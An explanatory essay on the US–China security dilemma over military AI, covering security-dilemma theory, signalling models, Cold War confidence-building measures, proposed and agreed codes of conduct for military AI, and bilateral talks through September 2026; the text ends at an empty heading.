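# Easing the AI security dilemma: confidence-building, reassurance and verification

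## Why rivals arm out of fear, and how reassurance can work

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. The second state arms in response, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. They can both end up poorer and in more danger, even if each wanted only to be left alone. Scholars of international relations have used the idea to explain naval races, the approach of the First World War and much of the Cold War. More recently, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), above all to the United States and China, which are each building AI into their armed forces while watching the other do the same. Proposals for easing the dilemma include hotlines, codes of conduct for military AI, talks between officials or experts, and technical checks on the chips that train and run AI models. All of them draw on older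 thinking about why frightened states arm and what might persuade them to stop.

### Two accounts of how rivals come to blows

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz began from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to protect them. Groups without such an authority worry about attack, so they gather power. Their neighbours then feel less secure and gather power too. Since nobody ever feels entirely safe, the cycle continues, even if none of them means harm.

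The political scientist Robert Jervis illustrated the problem with the British navy in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany began building a large navy before 1914, British ministers called it a weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis thought they were right but overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to Britain.

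The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not know they are in one. A government that thinks its peaceful aims are obvious will read a rival's alarm as proof of bad intent. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, agreed at a Senate hearing that only a state planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty, which would make any Soviet objection an admission of aggressive plans.

Wars can also start for reasons other than fear, and *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) contrasts two models of how they begin. In the spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility although they could settle their differences, and the threats each makes to keep the peace deepen the other's suspicion. In the deterrence model, war starts with a real aggressor that doubts its opponents will fight. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course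 on American foreign policy, explains how concessions to such an aggressor backfire. The aggressor concludes that its threats produced the concession, so it makes new demands with new threats. When the conceding state finally stands firm, the aggressor does not believe it and pushes too far, and war follows.

Conciliation is therefore the remedy in one model and the cause of war in the other. According to the handout, concessions are most dangerous when the other side is an aggressor and knows it, when its claims are illegitimate, when it is strong, and when the concession adds to its power to take more. The last condition matters for AI because advanced chips, once handed over, add to the recipient's power in this way.

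Jervis argues that supporters of the two models are really disagreeing about what a particular rival wants. A visible build-up on both sides does not settle that question. Japan and the United States traded ever harsher measures through the 1930s, but the exchange mostly revealed an existing conflict, since Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China. Rising military spending on AI by the United States and China is likewise compatible with either model. Jervis thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, but he advised choosing policies that would not fail disastrously if the guess about the rival was wrong. He therefore recommended combining firmness with reassurance, meaning action to convince a rival that one does not intend to attack or exploit it.

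### Why AI fits the dilemma

The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on the weapons involved. Jervis asked whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell offensive equipment from defensive equipment. The second question matters more. If a state can protect itself with equipment that plainly cannot be used to attack, such as a line of forts, its neighbours have little to fear from its precautions. They can recognise it as a security-seeker (a state that wants only to keep what it has), they get early warning if it starts buying offensive weapons, and they can agree with it to ban those weapons.

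Possessing a general-purpose AI model does not reveal what its owner means to do with it. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues point out in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (2024) that developers can adapt a single model to summarise intelligence reports, label satellite images, pick targets or automate cyber operations. They add that lying is easier when the technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. Shoker led geopolitics research at OpenAI at the time, so this is a view from inside the industry.

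An analyst can count tanks in a satellite photograph, but can't tell from a photograph of a data centre whether the software inside is scheduling repairs or planning strikes. Software that helps engineers find and fix weaknesses in their own country's networks can also find weaknesses in a rival's.

This problem has a precedent. Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to sort offensive from defensive weapons. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought a weapon was offensive or defensive depending on which end of it one was looking at. The British Foreign Secretary, John Simon, replied that some cases were clear even if the line between the two was blurred. Some uses of AI can probably be classified clearly too, but a rival mostly sees the chips and the general models, which are the hardest to classify.

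### When restraint pays

A small example shows how fear can change a rival's choice. Two rivals each decide whether to restrain their military AI or to arm. The table gives one rival's payoffs, using illustrative numbers.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 1 |
| **State arms** | 3 | 2 |

This is the order of preferences in the Stag Hunt, a story Jervis takes from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. But any of them might leave to chase a rabbit, and a hunter who expects the others to leave does better to leave too.

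Let *p* be the chance that the rival shows restraint. On average, restraint then yields 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and arming yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 1 + 3*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 1/2. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome will still arm if each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will show restraint.

The threshold rises with the harm a state expects from being the only one to hold back, which Jervis considered the strongest driver of the dilemma. If a state can withstand being cheated, so that its payoff from holding back alone is 1.5 instead of 1, it needs only about a 33% chance that its rival will also hold back. If it expects catastrophe and puts that payoff at −4, it needs about 86%. American advocates of the hydrogen bomb reasoned in the second way, holding that disaster was all but certain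 if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. Their opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to wait. People who expect a lead in AI to be decisive are in effect arguing for a very high threshold, which modest reassurance will not meet.

If arming alone pays 5 instead of 3, a state prefers getting ahead to shared restraint. Arming then pays 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is one more than restraint at every value of *p*. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint would arm. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and reassurance alone fails here because fear is not the obstacle. Something has to change the payoffs, such as the prospect of losing long-run cooperation, or inspections that catch cheating early enough to prevent the gain. Much of the disagreement about AI agreements is about whether the leaders concerned prefer getting ahead to shared restraint.

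### What a signal can change

When fear is the obstacle, a state needs to make its rival more confident in its restraint. Declarations of peaceful intent do little, since an aggressor can make them just as easily. A costly signal, an act that would set back a state with hostile aims, helps because others can learn something from it about the aims of the state that sends it.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival only seeks security and a 60% chance that it is an aggressor. Suppose also that 80% of security-seekers would send a certain signal, but only 20% of aggressors would. Out of 100 such rivals, 32 security-seekers (80% of 40) and 12 aggressors (20% of 60) would send it. A government that sees the signal should therefore raise its estimate that the rival is a security-seeker to 32/44, or about 73%. A statement that half of each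 group would make leaves the estimate at 40% (20/50). If the rival could have sent the signal but did not, the estimate should fall to 8/56, or about 14%.

A security-seeker may still arm out of fear, so the 73% is not the same as *p* in the earlier example. If aggressors always arm, a belief of 73% puts *p* above one half only when security-seekers hold back at least 69% of the time. Each side has to trust the other and also believe that the other trusts it.

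Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that such signals are possible when trustworthy states will run greater risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Kydd's 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, models this as a two-round game with smaller stakes in the first round than in the second. Security-seekers and aggressors both lose if a rival exploits them, but only aggressors also give up a prize when they cooperate. There should therefore always be some first-round stakes that a security-seeker will risk and an aggressor will not forgo. Kydd concluded that security-seekers can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at the start. The book illustrates the game with Mikhail Gorbachev, who withdrew from Afghanistan and eastern Europe, as an expansionist Soviet leader would hardly have done.

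Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, argue that in practice any gesture large enough to be convincing is too dangerous to make. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this claim in a laboratory experiment with 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates. They paired the players at random and gave each the incentives of either a security-seeker or an aggressor. The security-seekers' payoffs were evenly spaced, like the 4, 3, 2 and 1 above. Players knew the probability that their partner was a security-seeker (one in three, one in two or two in three). Each pair played two rounds, and the first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice those of the second.

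The results went in the direction Kydd had predicted. Security-seekers made fewer than 60% of the cooperative opening moves at the lowest stakes, so such a move revealed little about a player's motives, but they made nearly 85% at the highest stakes. Pairs of security-seekers cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate. But they cooperated far less than the theory predicts, and initial distrust reduced cooperation substantially. When the chance of a friendly partner was one in three, 60–80% of pairs of security-seekers failed to cooperate, even at intermediate stakes. The players were students playing for a dollar, not governments with intelligence services, so the direction of these effects probably carries over better than their size. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that one well-chosen gesture will turn a deeply suspicious rivalry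 around.

The psychologist Charles Osgood had offered a more gradual method in 1962, which also serves as an answer to the deterrence model. A state would announce a series of small conciliatory steps in advance and carry them out on schedule without waiting for a bargain. It would choose steps that the rival could check, invite the rival to respond in kind, and take larger steps only as the rival did so. It would always keep enough force to retaliate against an attack. An aggressor that took the first few concessions without responding in kind would gain little and reveal its intentions, while a frightened rival would have time to notice a pattern. The method's weakness, which Yoder and Haynes measured, is that aggressors can easily imitate small steps, so the steps have to grow before they prove much.

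### Confidence-building in the Cold War

In practice, the superpowers mostly took more modest steps than either Osgood or Kydd had in mind. Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are arrangements that make a rival's behaviour easier to interpret without limiting its forces much. The Atlantic Council's *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* (2021) traces them to the Berlin and Cuban crises, after which Washington and Moscow looked for ways to keep the next crisis under control. In 1963 they set up a hotline between the two capitals. It revealed almost nothing about either side's intentions, since even an aggressor wants to avoid an accidental nuclear war, but it let leaders ask each other questions before acting on a guess.

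For years before the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, American and Soviet ships and aircraft shadowed, buzzed and sometimes hit one another. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. According to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staff settled the text in two nine-day sessions, and the Americans insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. The Federation of American Scientists lists the main duties as taking steps to avoid collisions, keeping out of the other side's formations, avoiding manoeuvres in busy sea lanes, and keeping surveillance ships at a safe distance. Neither navy gave up any vessels. Compliance was easy to check because a crew could see any dangerous manoeuvre made against it.

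Pedrozo (2012) reports that incidents between the U.S. and Soviet navies fell from one hundred a year to forty within two years of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement's entry into force. The Naval Historical Foundation (2016) also describes a substantial drop over the first decade. These figures do not prove that the agreement caused the drop. The historian David Winkler, cited in a U.S. Naval Institute article, attributes the earlier incidents to the Soviet naval build-up, the American war in Vietnam, and the resulting closeness of the two fleets. The United States left Vietnam in 1973, within Pedrozo's two-year period. The two governments also signed the agreement at a summit meant to improve relations generally, so both may already have been telling their captains to avoid confrontations.

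The events of 1983 are better evidence. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and the American fleet commander recalled that the harassment then stopped. This was one of the worst moments of the late Cold War, so general goodwill cannot have been the reason. But the agreement had limits. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

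On land, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 introduced advance notice of large military exercises, so that neighbours would not mistake a drill for the start of an invasion. It set the threshold at 25,000 troops and the notice period at 21 days, and let each state decide whether to invite observers. The Stockholm Document of 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice period to 42 days and gave participants the right to inspect on site. The Stockholm rules came closest of all these measures to a costly signal, because a state that meant to attack under cover of an exercise would lose the advantage of surprise.

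CBMs can also outlast the goodwill that produced them. Shoker and colleagues note that Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States after invading Ukraine. The Atlantic Council paper argues that CBMs helped prevent conflict in the Cold War, since its calmest years were the ones with détente and CBMs. This argument has the same problem as the incident counts, because rivals sign CBMs when relations are already improving. The paper also concedes that no CBM will stop a state determined to overturn the existing order.

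Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed borrowing from these Cold War measures for AI, and a 2021 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, developed the idea into specific measures. The 2020 paper based its case more on uncertainty than on trust, arguing that no state can be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of war until armed forces have fought with it, and that talking might help states learn faster. It also warned that the old measures grew out of particular conditions and would probably fail if states copied them unchanged. A captain in 1972 could see the other ship coming, but few encounters involving military AI are as easy to observe.

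## Proposed and agreed rules of conduct for military AI

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre adapted the Cold War measures into a list of options for AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They offered the options as ideas to examine, without endorsing any. They thought talk of an AI arms race was exaggerated because armed forces were still spending fairly little on AI, but they saw three ways in which military AI could start or widen a war that nobody wanted.

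### Three sources of risk

AI could change warfare as a whole, above all by speeding it up. Some Chinese writers expect a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for people to direct, and some Americans call the same prospect "hyperwar". A government that would prefer to keep people in charge might still hand decisions to machines because it expects its rival to. Rivals may also find it harder to estimate each other's strength once that strength lies mostly in software.

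Other risks come from the limits of machine learning. A system can perform well in tests and fail when conditions change, and there is almost no real data on rare events such as a nuclear attack. A state that expects its rival to deploy first may still cut testing short. Horowitz and Scharre added that a human crew can follow an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while the machines of 2021 could not. Language models have since become much better at following broad instructions, which weakens this point. However, a rival still cannot see what instructions a machine has received, and commanders who lose radio contact with a machine cannot recall it after a ceasefire.

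Using AI in some missions is dangerous even if the software works as intended. For example, operators watching for incoming missiles may trust an algorithm's warning more than they should.

| Source of risk | Measures that CNAS considered | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI's broad effects on warfare | Published principles, unofficial talks between experts, talks between armed forces, a code of conduct | A vague code may take the place of a firmer one, and a state that holds back because of it can be cheated |
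| Limits of machine learning | Public commitments to testing, openness about test procedures, common testing standards, joint civilian research on safety, an incidents agreement, markings on autonomous systems, areas closed to them | Better testing makes a rival's weapons work better, markings can mislead, and states disagree most about the areas where closure would help most |
| Nuclear operations | Human control of every launch decision, no nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers or submarines | A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want automatic retaliation |

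Horowitz and Scharre expected that states would promise human control of nuclear launches mostly when they already intended to maintain it. Such states would therefore lose little if another signatory cheated, but they would also learn little from its signature. The promise could still reduce the danger of an accident if it led a wavering government to rule out automatic launch.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

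The most concrete proposal in the CNAS report is an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

An uncrewed patrol vessel is crossing disputed waters when a foreign destroyer approaches. The vessel holds its course and passes within two hundred metres. The destroyer's captain cannot tell whether an officer ashore ordered the close pass, the software chose it, or something has broken. The vessel's owners may not know either, if they have lost contact with it. If the captain takes the manoeuvre for an attack and fires, the owners have to decide whether the destroyer meant to start a fight.

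Under an agreement, the owners would have told the other navy they were sending autonomous vessels into the area. The vessel would follow common rules on distance and right of way, and it might carry lights or broadcast a signal to show it was autonomous. Both sides could also declare that their autonomous vessels would fire only if fired upon. If the vessel came too close anyway, the captain could ask about it over a direct line before acting, and officers from the two navies would review the incident later.

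The agreement would not require either navy to reveal its code. A captain cannot inspect the software on the other navy's vessel but can see whether the vessel keeps its distance, so compliance would be easier to check than for most rules about AI. Horowitz and Scharre wanted rules that states would follow out of self-interest, much as drivers keep to one side of the road to avoid a crash.

The evidence cited in these proposals gives reasons for caution. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea or in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between them continued. Before the First World War, the law required warships to follow certain procedures when they stopped merchant ships. Submarines could not do this without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so the rules collapsed. Rules for autonomous vessels could fail in the same way if obeying them meant giving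 up what makes the vessels useful.

In 1972, American and Soviet captains had a reason to keep clear of each other because a collision could kill their own crews. A navy risks less by harassing a vessel with nobody aboard, which also counts against the proposal. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016, and a rule that such vessels never fire first could make them even more tempting to harass. However, a government can overlook the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of sailors.

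The idea has had some support in China. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, argued in February 2020 for US–China confidence-building measures that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. But governments have not adopted it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, still describes it as something states could negotiate.

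Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, now makes a more modest case for it. The 2021 report stressed that outsiders could observe a machine's behaviour, while the 2026 article puts more weight on notifying rivals and sharing information. The article says the original agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and that a new one would probably work best in peacetime. It also warns that American worries about China catching up in AI may make Washington reluctant to disclose much.

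### Measures for AI laboratories

Companies build most of the leading general-purpose models, so some measures would have to involve them. OpenAI and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on this in 2023, with participants from Anthropic, Microsoft and several research institutes. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) sets out their proposals, which include crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, and joint exercises in which teams try to make a model misbehave. Laboratories could also label AI-generated content, share test data, and publish "system cards", which describe a model's uses, limits and test results.

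The participants did not settle what should count as an incident, or why a company or state would report one honestly. They also recognised that a rival might overstate or understate its model's abilities in a system card, and that outsiders often cannot check. Hotlines can fail because the other side does not answer. The Chinese military did not take the American defence secretary's call when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023.

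The workshop and the CNAS report differ on whether rivals can safely share safety research. Shoker and colleagues thought they often could, because research on making models safe is largely separate from research on making them more capable. Horowitz and Scharre worried that making a rival's weapons more reliable would also make them more effective. The risk depends on the research being shared. A method for stopping a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb wouldn't improve a missile, but a better way of testing image recognition could improve an enemy's targeting. In the second case, a state has to decide whether a rival's accidents are more dangerous to it than the rival's more effective weapons.

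### The Political Declaration

The United States announced its own set of rules in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. No other country publicly signed on at that point. After negotiations, the United States issued a revised text in November as the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The declaration is not legally binding.

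The February text, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists point by point, had twelve guidelines. The November text has ten measures and a separate list of commitments. The main differences are these:

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans stay in control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No mention |
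| Human judgement | Personnel exercise care, including appropriate levels of human judgement | Personnel exercise care |
| Shutting systems down | States build in the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves | Switching off is one example of a suitable safeguard |
| Exports | States discuss how to apply the guidelines to exports of military AI | No mention |
| Overtrust in machines | No specific mention | Training should reduce it |

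The nuclear clause was dropped because of objections from many of the states that joined, not because of rival nuclear powers. According to Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, these states were unwilling to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought this would make the weapons seem legitimate. Dropping the clause did not change American policy. The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control in a 2022 paper for members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025). Depp also mistakenly reports that the new text dropped a promise of further talks, but that promise is among its commitments.

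The most useful measures for reassurance are those that make accidents less likely. States should test their systems rigorously throughout their working lives, define what each system is for, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones. They should also train personnel to understand what a system can and cannot do. Horowitz illustrates the need for this training with a case from 2003, when American forces fired on friendly aircraft because they trusted Patriot missile batteries too much to identify aircraft correctly.

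A rival would see very little of how a state carries out the Political Declaration on military AI. The declaration calls for audits of how states develop military AI, but only by a state's own defence staff. Steene, a Pentagon official who worked on the declaration, and Jenks, an Army legal adviser, say explicitly in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) that outsiders need not have access. The only commitment to inform outsiders is to release "appropriate information" about how a state is carrying out the measures, and each state decides what is appropriate.

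Support grew quickly and then levelled off. Thirty-two states had endorsed the new text when Vice President Kamala Harris announced it on 1 November 2023, and 46 had by the middle of the month. DefenseScoop (2024) reported close to 60 endorsers in October 2024, and Horowitz put the number at 60 in 2026. The endorsers include most of America's close allies, but also Singapore, Bahrain, Libya and Ukraine. In March 2024 Breaking Defense listed China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and India among the states that had not endorsed the text. Israel and Pakistan had not either, so only three of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined.

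The endorsers first met that month in Maryland. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) counts 161 participants from 60 countries. They planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. American officials hoped to hold a conference every year, with workshops and war games in between. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the invitation alone had been useful, because governments had to work out which of their agencies dealt with military AI. By February 2026, however, Horowitz and Kahn were describing the group's training and assistance work in the past tense. Their *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* suggests that the REAIM summits take over some of it.

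### China and the REAIM summits

China is not among the supporters of the American declaration, although some reports count it as one. It endorsed a different document from the same summit in The Hague, the REAIM Call to Action, but declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action at the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024. Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons* notes that the Blueprint, which nearly 60 countries supported, called for human control over nuclear weapons. Two months later Xi Jinping affirmed that principle with President Biden, so disagreement with it does not explain the refusal in Seoul.

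The third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, drew less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its final document, *Pathways to Action*, and the United States joined China in not endorsing it. Like the earlier summits' documents, it is voluntary, but it comes closer to the CNAS list than their general principles did. It invites states to share their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, hold joint exercises, explore visits to each other's facilities, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. It qualifies most of these steps with phrases such as "where feasible and consistent with national security."

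Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) does not give either government's official reasons, but people at the summit offered explanations for why few countries signed. Several delegates said tension between Washington and its European allies had made countries wary of joint statements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones to accept them.

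Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the Chinese foreign ministry's own account of the meeting. The head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, said that weapons should always remain under human control, that states should stop pursuing absolute military advantage, and that China would not enter an AI arms race. Li wanted the United Nations to lead on rules. The account gives no reason for China's refusal to sign. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, suggested that China found terms such as "responsible use" too vague, feared that the rules would lock in the West's lead, and wanted to keep its options open while catching up. This is a journalist's interpretation, but analysts had similarly told Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post in 2023 that China preferred taking part in multilateral discussions to limiting its military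 options.

Votes at the United Nations fit that description of China and show how far the American position had moved. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal talks on military AI in Geneva. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution, while China neither opposed it nor abstained (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). China did abstain on a separate resolution on autonomous weapons that anticipated negotiations on actual rules.

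In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI, which Britain will pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents, neither of which the Political Declaration or the REAIM documents require. The Compact is still only a proposal, but talks in the G20 would at least include China, Russia and India, the main countries that have not endorsed the Political Declaration.

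### Whether unverified promises can help

A government preparing for war could endorse every measure in the Political Declaration, because nobody would inspect its weapons or penalize it for ignoring the text. Endorsing the declaration is therefore far from a costly signal. On the day the first draft appeared, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) welcomed it but judged it too weak for the risks.

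The United States and China did not sign in A Coruña, possibly because the promises would have constrained them. Afina's remark suggests that governments feel more constrained as the wording becomes more specific. But the United States had supported the 2024 Blueprint and then stayed out in 2026 under a different administration. If a change of government or a quarrel with allies can decide whether a state signs, its decision is weak evidence of whether it intends to attack anyone.

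Defenders of such agreements can reply that preventing accidents does not require trust. Even an aggressor wants its weapons to hit what it aims at, so its rivals can believe it has some interest in testing them. Officials who want more testing can also cite an international commitment when they argue with colleagues who are in a hurry. Countries with less experience can learn from others before they buy military AI. Officers who have met at workshops may find it easier to sort out a misunderstanding later.

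This is a good argument for the Declaration's meetings, but it applies mainly to the states that attend them. An American officer who has spent two days with Canadian and Portuguese colleagues is no better prepared to ask a Chinese officer about a drone. Common testing standards could reduce accidents on both sides of a rivalry even if the two sides had no contact, but each would still have to guess whether the other was applying the standards.

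The border between China and India offers better evidence that rules can work between states that distrust each other. In 1996 and 2005, the two countries agreed to limit what their troops could do there. The agreements did not prevent deadly fighting in 2020, but both sides mostly refrained from using firearms, and CNAS concludes that this probably kept deaths down. Soldiers could see whether the other side was shooting. A captain could likewise see how far away an uncrewed vessel was, but not whether its makers had tested the software properly.

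## US–China talks, from unofficial meetings to an incident channel

American and Chinese experts discussed military AI for several years before their governments did. They met in Track II dialogues, where academics, retired officers and former officials talk without representing their governments. Participants can suggest ideas that an official could not raise without seeming to make an offer, and either government can ignore an idea that is poorly received.

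### Unofficial talks and their influence

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its early leaders were John Allen, a retired US Marine general and then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, which illustrates the subject matter, compares ways of deciding which AI-driven military crises governments should deal with first, for instance by how likely they are, how badly they would hurt civilians, or how soon the technology will be ready for use.

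The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together computer scientists instead of strategists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They also proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

It is hard to show that any of this reached governments. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says its dialogue with Tsinghua laid the groundwork for the statement on nuclear weapons that Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024. But Brookings helped convene the talks, so it has a reason to rate them highly. The idea also did not start there, as the United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise in 2022. The dialogue may have given Chinese experts five years to get used to the idea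 and explain it to officials at home, but confirming that would take an account from the Chinese side.

The timing of the 2026 incident channel also suggests that unofficial talks may have influenced it. On 17 September, Reuters reported on American and Chinese experts from a dialogue "whose work helps inform official discussions" (carried by AsiaOne as *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, and that either government could then have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists their proposals: nuclear systems that AI must not touch, human control over major cyberattacks, and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous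 AI.

Just over a week later the two governments agreed to set up such a line. However, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), a Lawfare article, had proposed a line for both civilian and military systems more than two years earlier, and by September 2026 American officials were already working on one. The experts may have helped make the idea respectable, but they probably did not put it on the agenda that month.

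### Geneva and the Biden–Xi statement

Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. China also wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for setting AI rules. The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

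The two presidents made more progress when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's summary of the meeting also included the point about nuclear weapons.

The nuclear promise did not require either side to give up anything it was known to want, and neither can check whether the other is keeping it. It mattered mostly because China had joined in making it, two months after declining to endorse the same principle of human control at the REAIM summit in Seoul. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American group that favours a restrained foreign policy, called the emphasis on human control a modest but significant opening for wider arms control talks.

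The promise covers only the decision to use the weapons. AI can still look for incoming missiles, judge whether a warning is real, and recommend a response. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that these uses alone are dangerous. In a crisis, AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm them with information. For example, a president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning that an AI system rates as 98% certain. The president would still control the decision but would have no time to find out how the system reached that rating. A stricter agreement might require a separate sensor to confirm any such warning, but checking compliance would mean inspecting some of a state's most secret systems.

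### The summits of 2026

Official US–China talks on AI resumed under President Trump. During his visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two governments agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they were working on protocols to keep AI from being misused in cyberattacks, according to the OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026). Both governments worried that advanced models could reach groups outside government control. Preventing cyberattacks by such groups is an easier place to start than military AI, because protecting China from criminal hackers does not make the United States less safe.

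The leaders also announced a relationship of "strategic stability", though they seem to have meant different things by it. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that Washington emphasized deals and Beijing a doctrine. Stanford's DigiChina project consulted specialists for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and they were uncertain how promising the new channels were.

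Officials next discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade talks, so economic officials were leading a conversation that is partly about weapons. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent used that weekend's meetings to press for an incident channel.

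Xi then made a state visit to Washington. As the visit ended on 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had not reached a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel, and the Chinese government confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions.

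| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

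"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text kept the usual term. The difference would matter only if American officials took "super intelligence" to mean just the most advanced systems. China might then count a malfunctioning patrol drone as an incident when the United States would not.

Military communications are being handled separately. China's foreign ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), though the ministry's one-page statement gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

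### What happened in November

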